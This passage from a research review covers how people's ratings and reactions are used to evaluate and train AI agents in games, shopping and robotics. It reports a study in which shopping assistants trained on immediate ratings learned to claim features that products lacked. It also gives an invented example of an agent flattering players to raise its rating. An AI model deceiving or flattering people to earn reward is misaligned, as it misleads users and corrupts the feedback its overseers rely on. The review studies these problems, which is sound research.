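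Direct tests of these effects on ratings of AI agents are hard to find, and the indirect evidence is unclear. In Ferreira and colleagues' Alexa data, people who finished their task gave higher ratings, but this could reflect either the good ending or the fact that the conversation had achieved its purpose. In the target-catching game from *Human-AI Collaboration*, the order effect favoured the agent people met first, so the most recent agent doesn't always have an advantage. However, that result concerns the order of agents, not the order of events within a round.

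Researchers control the agent's mistakes, so they could easily test whether the timing of those mistakes affects ratings. The agent would block corridors the same number of times for every player, but at the start of the round for some and at the end for others. A one-minute round may be too short for memory to matter much. Memory could matter more after a half-hour conversation, or when one questionnaire covers three kitchens.

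Asking after every round limits how much people have to remember, and software can record session length and the number of mistakes without asking anyone. Whether a designer should correct for the peak-end effect depends on the purpose of the rating. In the cold-water experiment, people chose what to repeat based on what they remembered, so a rating given from memory may better predict whether someone will use an agent again, although it is a worse measure of how pleasant the session was while it lasted.

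### Outcomes that come after the question

A caller who gets a wrong address from a restaurant agent may be perfectly satisfied until the taxi arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish between foresight, where people judge an agent by what they expect to happen, and hindsight, where they judge it by what did happen. In simplified form:

Foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

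Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking 8K resolution, and U(s) is how good that state is for the buyer. b(s) is the probability the buyer assigns to s after talking to the agent. P(s) is the probability of s under a model of the world that the agent's words can't influence.

Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the buyer and one without it is worth −1. A buyer who is 90% sure that the television has 8K expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it doesn't have 8K, the hindsight value is −1. The agent can raise the buyer's expected value just by sounding confident.

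Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants built on small language models. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper and judged which of two conversations was better. When the larger model judged immediately after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but lowered the benefit to the shopper, and the assistant learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

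In the alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the shopper's requirement before the judge compared the conversations. The simulation can contain errors, but training doesn't reward the assistant for causing them, because its words don't affect the simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues then tested one assistant of each kind with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a product requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. Actual benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option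 divided by the price paid.

| What the assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An ordinary post-interaction questionnaire would have produced only the immediate ratings in the first column, where the two assistants look the same. Those ratings correlated with actual benefit for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other (p = 0.47). Researchers who validate a satisfaction item on an honest agent therefore can't assume that it will work on one that misleads people.

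The experiment made hindsight unusually easy. The researchers gave participants a requirement to shop for, and participants got a clear yes or no within minutes. Someone who asks an agent for career advice may wait years for the outcome and never learn how the other option would have gone. The experiment also used only ten scenarios, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for other purchases.

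Outside a simulation, the obvious remedy is to ask again once the outcome is known, but by then people have had more time to forget the conversation, and fewer of them may answer. Records of returned products or deleted code can partly replace that second answer. The problem is smaller in games such as *Overcooked*, where the outcome is already known when the questions appear.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

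Even people who know the outcome may not know how much the agent contributed, because they don't see how the task would have gone without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, directly compared work done with and without AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

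Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI, but after the study they estimated that it had shortened their tasks by 20%. Before starting, they had predicted a 24% reduction. Outside experts also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

If a developer spends 119 minutes on a task with AI and thinks AI saved 20%, they are implicitly assuming that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The estimate based on the experiment's average is 100 minutes.

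The measured times were also self-reported. Developers recorded how long they spent on each task, and their records showed a slowdown that they didn't notice when they looked back over the whole study. Those records could be wrong too, but if enthusiasm for AI had led developers to under-report the time they spent with it, the true slowdown would have been greater than 19%. The study doesn't establish why the final estimates were so far off. Duration neglect may have contributed, and so may the developers' own forecasts, since their final estimates differed from those forecasts by only four percentage points.

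Developers may still have had good reasons to like the tools, since work can feel easier even when it takes longer. But the final question was about time rather than preference, so their answer was factually wrong. A designer who had used "AI saved me time" as a reward would have rewarded tools that slowed developers down.

The 19% figure was measured with tools from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current coding agents. METR published a follow-up in February 2026. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, METR warned that selection effects could have distorted the results for newly recruited developers and called them "very weak evidence". Selection is a serious problem for this design because, for example, developers who depend heavily on AI may refuse to join a study that forbids it on half their tasks, which would leave out the people it helps most.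 The 2025 trial therefore remains the clearer evidence on the gap between perceived and measured benefit, even though its estimate of that benefit is out of date.

The remedy is to ask people about what they can observe, such as how long a task took, and to use random assignment to make the comparison. Game studies partly do this already, because each player usually meets several agents under the same conditions.

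### Credit for a partner that never adapts

In a cooperative game, people may also be unsure which player deserves the credit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, trained an *Overcooked* agent with a method called COLE, which gives an agent more practice with partners that are hard to cooperate with. In each of five kitchens, 130 students played once with the COLE agent and once with one of four other agents. After every game, they rated from 1 to 7 how good the teamwork was, how much the agent contributed to the team's success and how well they understood its intentions.

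COLE did well overall, but in the Coordination Ring kitchen it came slightly behind another agent, MEP. Li and colleagues saw in the recordings that MEP always circled counterclockwise, so people could easily plan around it, while COLE varied its route and got into more conflicts. The researchers concluded that MEP's predictability misled players about its contribution, intentions and teamwork. MEP behaved much like Partner A in the kitchen example.

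Results from games without people give this explanation some support. In the same kitchen, COLE averaged 166 points with other AI agents and MEP averaged 125, which suggests that MEP relied on its partners adapting to it.

But the players may have been mostly right. Their teams scored slightly more with MEP than with COLE in that kitchen. And if a partner always walks the same way, players who say they understand it are right. Only the rating of contribution could clearly be mistaken, and Li and colleagues didn't report how much of the work each player did. Their explanation also favours their own agent, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

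*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing it by measuring cooperation separately from both the score and the ratings. The study counted cases where one player's action made the other's possible, such as putting an onion on a counter for the other player to pick up. A case was constructive if the object ended up in a delivered soup and the players hadn't just passed it back and forth.

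In one study, 36 students played a cooking game with COLE, MEP and two other agents in two kitchens. In one kitchen, Counter Circuit, each player can cook alone, and the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the openings that people created for working together. Yet players' average rating of the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" was 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3.

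This is a similar gap, but it is smaller than the percentages make it look:

- An average of 3.33 is barely favourable, and people's general tendency to agree with statements could account for it.
- The significance test treated 169 answers as independent, although each player gave several.
- A player who puts an onion on a counter isn't always inviting the partner to take it.
- The measure gives an agent no credit for stepping aside, which players may reasonably count as a response.

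Players rated the agents as significantly more responsive in the Forced Coordination kitchen (p = 0.035), where the agents missed only 37% to 41% of the openings. The answers were therefore a better guide to which kitchen had more cooperation than to how much the agents cooperated.

Testing an agent with a partner that doesn't compensate for it can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in the ratings. Biswas and colleagues wrote a simple program that kept placing onions on the counter in the Counter Circuit kitchen and left the rest to the agent. Two of the four agents scored nothing with it, although one of them had averaged 41 points with people in the same kitchen. The program is much less flexible than a person, so a zero doesn't mean that the agent is useless, but it does suggest that people were doing a lot of the adapting.

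### Rewarding results or decisions

A designer who turns preferences into rewards also has to assume what those preferences are based on. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which measures how far an agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results:

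Regret = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

V* is the most the agent could still earn from a given situation. Suppose two clips of a chef in a kitchen each start with 60 points still available. In the first, the chef delivers a soup for 20 points but leaves such a mess that only 30 more are possible, so the regret is 60 − (20 + 30) = 10. In the second, the chef prepares well without delivering anything, so all 60 points remain available and the regret is zero. The second clip is therefore better by regret, even though the first has the higher partial return.

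When luck is involved, regret depends on how good each action was on average, not on how it happened to turn out. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was still a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a game where a van makes deliveries on a grid, and 50 of them then gave 1,812 preferences between short clips. The researchers compared two models of those preferences, partial return and regret, using a loss where lower is better. Guessing had a loss of 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. This means that guessing gave the option people chose a probability of 50%, while partial return typically gave it about 54% and regret about 57%. Regret predicted the preferences better than partial return, but neither model came close to explaining people's choices.

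The difference matters more when a reward model learns from the preferences. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the set of human preferences was small, but both models did well with large sets.

Comparing equally long clips by partial return also can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, just as comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model can't reveal a constant added to every utility. But that constant can change what the van should do. If the van loses a point at each step, it should hurry to its destination, and if it earns a point at each step, it should never arrive.

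Knox and colleagues point out that the two models are identical when the two sessions being compared start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Hanabi doesn't meet these conditions because the cards are dealt at random. A player who judges results will blame the agent for a bad deal, while one who judges decisions won't, and a rating of 3 doesn't show which kind of player gave it. Researchers can reduce the problem by dealing the same cards to every agent or by averaging over many games.

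Regret has its own weak point. It assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which a beginner at Hanabi often can't.

### What people think the agent can do

The best decision also depends on the skill of whoever carries it out. A clumsy driver should avoid a short cliff road that would be the best route for a perfect driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people judge an agent's actions partly by what they think the agent can do. Their model replaces the best possible behavior in the regret formula with the behavior the person expects from the agent.

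They tested whether such beliefs affect preferences by dividing people into three groups before asking for any judgements. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one.

People who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who saw the safe video did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

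The analysis used only 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed the quality checks. It also used only the answers in which they were extremely confident. The crash video may also have worked by making accidents easier to imagine, regardless of what participants believed about this car. Participants' written comments suggest their beliefs did change, since those who saw the crash described the car's abilities less favourably.

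Wrong beliefs about how an agent behaves can lead to a worse agent. In a small simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues generated preferences from different assumptions about how often the agent would move at random. An agent that never moved at random earned an average of 7.9 with preferences based on that correct assumption, and 3.5 with preferences based on the assumption that half its moves were random. But for an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, preferences based on the assumption that it never did gave better results than preferences based on the correct rate.

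Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about an agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of questions. People who have just played with an agent already have some of this information, but a one-minute round won't show them much. They may guess the rest from what they know about other AI systems.

### Changing the screen, the training and the question

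Instead of finding a model that fits people's answers, researchers can try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They compared each change with a control group and tested whether it moved preferences towards partial return or towards regret:

| Change | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
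|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it, then ask about the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people in one game, then ask about another | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The first change isn't practical because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward. The second and third need a lot of training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

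The last change, rewording the question, takes almost no effort. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the reward collected and where the van ended up. The wording instead moved answers significantly towards a different model, regret, which shows that even researchers who study question wording can't reliably predict its effect.

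Most of the changes also led to better learned rewards. One exception was training people to follow partial return in the same game, which made their answers fit the model better but made the rewards learned from them worse. A close fit therefore doesn't help much if the model is a poor guide to the task. The experiments on training and wording had only nine or ten people per group, each of whom gave many answers, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results.

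These methods suit a designer who wants people to act as expert judges of a known goal, but they are less suitable for finding out which partner people like. In the kitchen, a player could think that Partner A made better decisions and still prefer Partner B. If a researcher trains the player to judge only the decisions, the answers will be more consistent but will miss the preference that the questionnaire was supposed to capture. Asking about decisions and preference separately avoids this.

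### Politeness and unusual participants

People may also adjust their answers to please the researcher, which psychologists call experimenter demand. One check on this is to give participants a choice of partner that has real consequences, as McKee and colleagues did.

People can be polite even to a machine when they rate it. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) found that people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on another computer or on paper. An agent that asks for its own score may therefore get a higher one, and using a separate screen or form is an easy precaution.

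People can also answer differently when they know their answers will train a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they wanted it to have. This is a problem if the designer treats the answers as reports of what people enjoyed, but not necessarily if the designer wants to know how people think an agent should behave.

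Many of the participants in these studies are also unlike the people who will use such agents. Li and colleagues' 130 players were students, 70% of them men, and more than half had never played *Overcooked*. Biswas and colleagues also recruited students from their own university, aged 18 to 31. Beginners may value a predictable partner more than experienced players do, because they are still learning the controls. Researchers can check this by recruiting both groups and reporting their answers separately.

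Excluding questionnaires after the session can make a sample less representative. Li and colleagues removed 18 of 148 questionnaires for problems such as missing answers or zero points on every question. Some of those zeros may have come from people who skipped the questions, and others from people who disliked both partners. A separate attention check, which Dandekar and colleagues used, is a safer basis for exclusion because a rule based on the ratings can remove the most dissatisfied people.

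## Judgements tied to particular moments of an interaction

Some of these problems are smaller when people judge single moments instead of whole sessions. If a player could press a key each time Partner A blocked the corridor, the player wouldn't have to remember the round afterwards, and the designer would know which action the complaint was about. Each session would also supply many judgements instead of one.

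Pressing the key distracts the player, who has to look away from the soup. *Active interaction strategy generation for human-robot collaboration based on trust* makes the same objection to frequent questionnaires. Judgements of single moments also leave out the player's overall opinion of the partner. A player might press the key four times in a round and still prefer that partner.

### Marking recordings at DeepMind

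Having somebody judge a recording later spares the player. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind did this on a large scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using an agent in a simulated 3D house. In each five-minute episode, a person asked the agent questions or gave it instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. The agent had learned the basics by imitating recordings of two people interacting in this way.

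Raters then watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint, rewinding and fast-forwarding as they liked. They clicked wherever the agent came closer to the goal or made a mistake. Picking up the right object or asking a relevant question counted as progress. Wandering into the wrong room or knocking things over counted as a mistake.

The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater. The recordings total about 30,000 hours, although raters could skim them. Most research groups could not collect this many judgements.

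These marks show which moment a judgement refers to, but they don't capture the view of the person who interacted with the agent. The raters were observers, like the contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues, and they were instructed to judge progress towards the goal, not whether the agent was pleasant to work with.

### Comparing an episode with itself

The standard Bradley-Terry model needs two things to compare, and two open-ended episodes with different requests are hard to compare. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared two points in the same episode, an approach they call the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. If a rater marked progress between times t₁ and t₂, the model treats this as a preference for the situation at t₂:

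P(t₂ over t₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(t₂) − U(t₁)))

U(t) is the utility that a neural network assigns to everything the agent has seen and heard up to time t. Training adjusts the network by going through pairs of times in each episode:

- If there are only positive marks between the two times, the loss is −log P(later over earlier), which pushes the later utility up.
- If there are only negative marks, the loss is −log P(earlier over later), which pushes it down.
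- If there are no marks, the loss is C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))², which pulls the two utilities together. The constant C sets how strongly.
- If there are marks of both kinds, training skips the pair, because the marks don't show which time was better.

The reward for each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

The table below uses invented utilities for the tissue roll.

| What happens | Rater's mark | Utility afterwards | Reward |
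|---|---|---|---|
| The person asks for the roll on the bathtub | None | 0 | – |
| The agent picks up the roll | Positive | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| The agent drops it on the floor | Negative | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| The agent retrieves it and puts it on the bathtub | Positive | 2.0 | +1.7 |

The rewards add up to 2.0, the final utility minus the initial one. Here the marks determine the individual rewards and therefore the total, whereas return decomposition starts from a total and estimates how to divide it.

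Rewarding changes in utility also discourages a form of cheating. If every positive mark earned a point, an agent could collect points by repeatedly picking up the roll and dropping it. When changes are rewarded instead, the agent loses the reward when it drops the roll. The protection is incomplete because the training discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step, so a loss 17 steps away counts only half as much as an immediate one.

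Abramson and colleagues also trained a model to predict the marks themselves and used its predictions as rewards. The resulting agent was better than one trained only by imitation, but significantly worse than the one trained on changes in utility.

The network also needed examples of failure. About a third of the time, the training software replaced an episode's instruction, or one of the agent's remarks, with one from another episode and treated the result as a mistake. This trained the network to compare what the agent did with what the person had asked for.

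### How much the agent improved

Abramson and colleagues trained the agent without live people by replaying the recorded person's half of each episode while the agent acted freely. The recorded person couldn't respond to anything new the agent did, so the agent had little chance to learn from a real exchange. The agent also continued to train by imitation throughout.

In the final test, people played live five-minute episodes with the agent, gave it about 3.5 instructions per episode, and reported whether it had succeeded at each one. It succeeded at 89% of them, significantly more than the agent trained only by imitation. The paper gives this as 92% of the human success rate in some places and 93% in others, which implies that people in the agent's role succeeded at about 96%.

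The success rate on a scripted task, placing one object next to another, roughly doubled. The agent also beat an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters. Another agent, trained on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly when people made their own requests. This last result is the study's best argument for learning a reward from human judgements.

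The live test used a post-interaction question, and participants judged the agent trained using observers' marks to be more successful. This is evidence that observers can substitute for participants to some extent. But participants and observers probably agree easily on whether a tissue roll is on the bathtub, and they might agree less about whether the agent was annoying.

The team also used requests to build towers to test whether repeating the process would help. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent on the marks, collected 66,000 more episodes with that one, and trained again. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than people did. Across the study, gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving objects.

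Abramson and colleagues warn that their method may produce short-sighted agents. Raters tend to mark what is easy to judge at the time, and every mark counts equally. Since knocking over objects counts as a mistake, an agent might refuse to push a box aside even when the box blocks the only way to the goal. The researchers suggest collecting judgements of longer stretches, but those would be much scarcer, which is also the problem with session ratings.

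Some later researchers kept a reward for each step but replaced the human raters with a simulated user, as in *EIBench*, or a language model, as in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*. Other researchers asked the participants themselves to judge the agent while they play.

### The "questionable move" button

In their 2025 Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues added a button labeled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". Players could click it with little disruption to play, because Hanabi is turn-based. The researchers deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves and told players that clicking wouldn't change how the partner played.

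Thirteen percent of the clicks after an agent's discard concerned a card known to be playable, and 43% of the clicks after a play concerned a card known to be unplayable. These are shares of clicks, so they don't show how often players clicked after such a mistake.

The clicks do show that players singled out plays of cards known to be unplayable. In published figures from games between AI agents, this mistake made up at most about 11% of any agent's plays. If the agents made it about as often with people, it was roughly four times as common among the clicks as among the plays.

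This reaction doesn't show up in the ratings players gave at the end of each block of games, which had almost no correlation with how often the seven non-random agents played such cards. Somebody with only the ratings might miss that players minded the mistake, because it was too rare, or the agents differed in too many other ways, for it to affect the ratings visibly. Designers can use the button clicks to find which moves bother people, but the ratings are a better guide to how much those moves matter overall.

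The other clicks may be just as useful. Of the clicks that followed discards, 87% concerned something other than discarding a card known to be playable, and Siu and colleagues' definitions of obvious mistakes don't explain what was wrong with those moves. Reading through them would be a good way to find new features for a reward.

A missing click is harder to interpret. The player may have approved of the move, failed to notice it, or seen no point in clicking. Using clicks directly as penalties would also punish good moves that look bad. Siu and colleagues mention AlphaGo's Move 37 in its Go match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake but turned out to have decided the game. They suggest that such a move may damage trust in a cooperative game, so designers should either train agents not to make it or explain it to people beforehand.

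### Reactions on people's faces

People still have to press a button, whereas their facial expressions change without deliberate effort, and a camera records exactly when. This let GELI use listeners' smiles to divide a session score across the conversation. However, people's expressions may not show what they think.

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people, who each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes. The robot's script contained interruptions, irrelevant comments, and explanations with too much or too little information. After replying to each thing the robot said, people pressed a button to indicate whether the robot had made a mistake. These judgements were the ground truth, the answers that researchers treat as correct when they train and test a model. People marked a mistake in 27% of the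 2,600 exchanges.

A model that analysed their faces could not identify these exchanges. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random mistake above a random non-mistake, was 0.48, where guessing gives 0.5. The same method reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could detect clearly displayed confusion.

Human observers did no better. Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56% correctly, while calling all 20 fine would have been right 70% of the time. The observers agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it.

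The test set covered only about four people, because it held a tenth of the exchanges and kept each person's data together. Janssens and colleagues wonder whether the button changed people's behaviour. Somebody who is about to report a mistake with a button has less reason to frown at the robot.

Physical errors may be easier to detect. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, tested a robot arm that handed people parts for a bench and packed boxes. The researchers programmed the arm to make errors, such as failing to grasp a pipe. For 14 people, software monitored facial movements and remarks for signs of a problem. When it detected a sign while the arm was moving or just afterward, the arm paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" The other 14 people had to report errors themselves.

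In the bench task, the robot with the software learned of errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other robot. It detected 38.5% of the errors from people's faces and remarks, and people reported the rest. People also rated the robot with the software as a better teammate (a median of 5.2 against 4.4 out of 7). The ground truth for the detection rate was the errors that people said they had noticed, including any that the researchers hadn't planned.

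Stiber and colleagues' approach uses facial expressions only to decide when to ask the person, much as Su and colleagues' restaurant system used the uncertainty of a prediction. The expressions don't have to be reliable, because the judgement comes from the person's answer. This probably makes better use of a weak signal than training on it directly.

*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors outside the laboratory, reports that 98% of errors drew a reaction from users, and that users volunteered information about the error in 58% of cases. This does not necessarily contradict what Janssens and colleagues found, because a detector's accuracy also depends on what share of reactions follow an error. If people often frown and comment when the robot has made no error, a detector that flags every reaction will find nearly all the errors but raise many false alarms.

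### Brain activity

Researchers have studied the error-related potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity when a person perceives an error, as a possible reward signal. Electroencephalography (EEG) records it through electrodes on the scalp. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), the signal is appealing because it is involuntary and doesn't interrupt the task, but many systems need separate calibration for each user.

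Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, measured blood flow in the front of the brain using a headband that shines infrared light into it. This method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), is less disrupted by movement than EEG, but its signal lags five to seven seconds behind events, so it can identify a moment only roughly.

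The 25 participants watched or controlled agents in three tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft and playing *Flappy Bird*. The agents that people watched sometimes switched to deliberately bad actions. The ground truth came from the agent's behaviour, including how far its actions departed from those of ten near-optimal policies, and participants were not asked what they thought of each action.

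A model that classified the agent's behaviour as good or bad had an average F1 score of about 0.67 for people whose other data had been in the training set, where guessing gives 0.50. F1 combines the share of bad stretches that a model finds with the share of its "bad" labels that are correct. For new people, the average score was 0.49, and calibration with a fifth of a new person's data raised it to only about 0.55. The higher scores may also be too high, because overlapping stretches of the recording may have ended up in both training and test data.

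The method learns from observers, so the signal also depends on them paying attention. But participants described watching the spacecraft and *Flappy Bird* agents as "boring".

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot arm. The researchers added the decoded brain signal to different parts of the learning algorithm. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference, but the robot learned faster when they added it to the Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. The gains shrank when they deliberately corrupted the signal.

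The corruption test shows that the robot benefited from accurate labels, but not that it learned what people thought, because the decoder had learned to reproduce labels calculated from near-optimal behaviour. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match the participants' own judgements. If an observer preferred a slow, careful movement to the optimal one, that preference would count as an error in the decoder's training.

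Adding brain signals to the reward may work better in other settings. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added error-related potentials to the reward for a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm learned faster than it did with only occasional rewards from the task, although the benefit depended on the brain signal's weight.

### Heartbeat, skin and self-reported trust

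Attempts to measure trust usually include bodily signals such as heart rate and sweating. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people work with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The system was right either 67% or 84% of the time. Sensors recorded heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity and gaze, while participants regularly moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system.

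A regression based on sensor data, people's clicks and background questionnaires explained 64% of the variation in the slider ratings of trust on trials it hadn't been trained on. But those trials came from the same 12 people, who had each given 192 ratings. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from consistent differences in how generously people rate, which Wang and colleagues also measured among their users. Rindfuss and colleagues say future work should test the model on new people.

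*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar satellite task and only EEG. Its model treats trust as a hidden state that changes over time, and its estimates matched the slider ratings better than those of a model that considered each moment separately. Asking during the task reduces the memory and outcome biases of later ratings, but collecting the training data this way interrupted people every 30 seconds, which the model is meant to make unnecessary.

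### When the questionnaire is the ground truth

A slider is a one-item questionnaire that people answer many times during an interaction. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found that 24 of the 33 studies it reviewed measured trust mainly through self-reports. A sensor trained on self-reports reproduces only some of their errors.

Suppose that a person's answer A is the sum of their real judgement J, a bias B such as politeness or a good mood, and random error with an average of zero. A model that learns to predict the answer from a bodily signal s will, with enough data, estimate:

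E[A | s] = E[J | s] + E[B | s]

E[A | s] is the average answer for a given signal. Averaging removes the random error, so the model's predictions can be steadier than any single answer. Bias remains if it is related to the signal. If people in a good mood have a calmer heartbeat and also give higher ratings, the model will predict higher trust for people who are only in a good mood.

Agreement with the questionnaire can't reveal this problem, since a model that reproduced every bias would agree perfectly. To show that a new signal is better than the questionnaire, researchers have to compare both with something else. The options have different weaknesses:

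| Ground truth | Where researchers used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trust ratings | Rindfuss and colleagues; Qin and colleagues | Keeps any bias in how people describe their trust |
| A button press after each exchange | Janssens and colleagues | Needs little memory but is still a self-report |
| Errors that researchers planted | Part of the design by Stiber and colleagues | People may not notice an error or may not mind it |
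| Distance from near-optimal behaviour | Both studies by Santaniello and colleagues | Measures the agent's skill, not the person's opinion |
| A choice of partner that affects pay | McKee and colleagues, in Coins | Gives one answer per session and may partly reflect money |

Everyday behaviour is another way to measure trust. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists measures such as how often people follow a system's advice and how well the two perform together. These don't depend on how people describe their feelings, but *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* warns that the same decision to rely on a system can come from different attitudes. A person may accept advice because they trust it or because they have no time to check it.

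A choice with consequences is probably the best criterion for a designer who wants to know which partner people like. Researchers could record people's reactions and questionnaire answers in a test that ends with each person choosing one of two agents for a final paid round. They could then add up the moment-by-moment rewards for each agent, using a reward model fitted to other people's data, and check whether the totals and the questionnaire together predict the choices better than the questionnaire alone. The same test would work for button presses or raters' marks on a recording, and it would show whether judgements of single moments add up to the preference that people act on.

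## What happens when agents are trained to earn good ratings

A reward model that correctly predicts which of two agents people will choose can still be a poor target for training. Measuring ratings doesn't change an agent, but training on them shifts its behaviour towards whatever raises them. The agent may become a better partner, or it may only change how people see it.

Suppose the kitchen partner can also send short messages, and players rate it from 1 to 5. In this invented example, a partner that contributes nothing gets an average rating of 2.5. The average rises by 0.5 for each extra soup the partner helps deliver, and by 0.8 if the partner keeps telling the player that they work well together.

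| Policy | Extra soups | Rating from soups | Rating from messages | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Flattering | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

A learning algorithm that maximises the rating will learn the flattering policy, even though the team delivers one fewer soup. Players give higher ratings for help, by the same amount under both policies, but sending messages is an easier way to get the same rating. If players enjoy the messages, some of the 0.8 is also a benefit, so the designer must first decide how much to value their enjoyment.

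This is also why a model that predicts ratings accurately isn't necessarily good to train on. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their model's predictions and the actual change in heart reactions across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, but Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts.

### Helping players reach their own goals

The most encouraging results come from *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. Agents could already play at the level of top players, but Gao, Liu and colleagues wanted them to also make the game more enjoyable for their human teammates (*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, 2024).

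The researchers began by asking 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. Each player could vote for up to five goals, choosing from a list of eight or adding their own. A high MVP ("most valuable player") score got more votes than any other goal, including winning. The other three goals in the top five were to take part in more of the action, have more highlights and collect more resources. The researchers wrote a reward function for each of the top five goals except winning.

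Simply adding these rewards to the agent's usual reward went badly. The agent followed its human teammate around for the whole game, and the team won far less often. Skilled players collect plenty of resources without help, and the agent earned reward for that as well. So the researchers subtracted what the player would probably have achieved anyway:

Gain = G − V₀(s)

G is the discounted total of the player's goal rewards from situation s onwards. V₀(s) is a neural network's estimate of that total when the player is teamed with the original agent. A second network estimates the average size of the positive gains in each situation, and the agent gets extra credit for exceeding that average.

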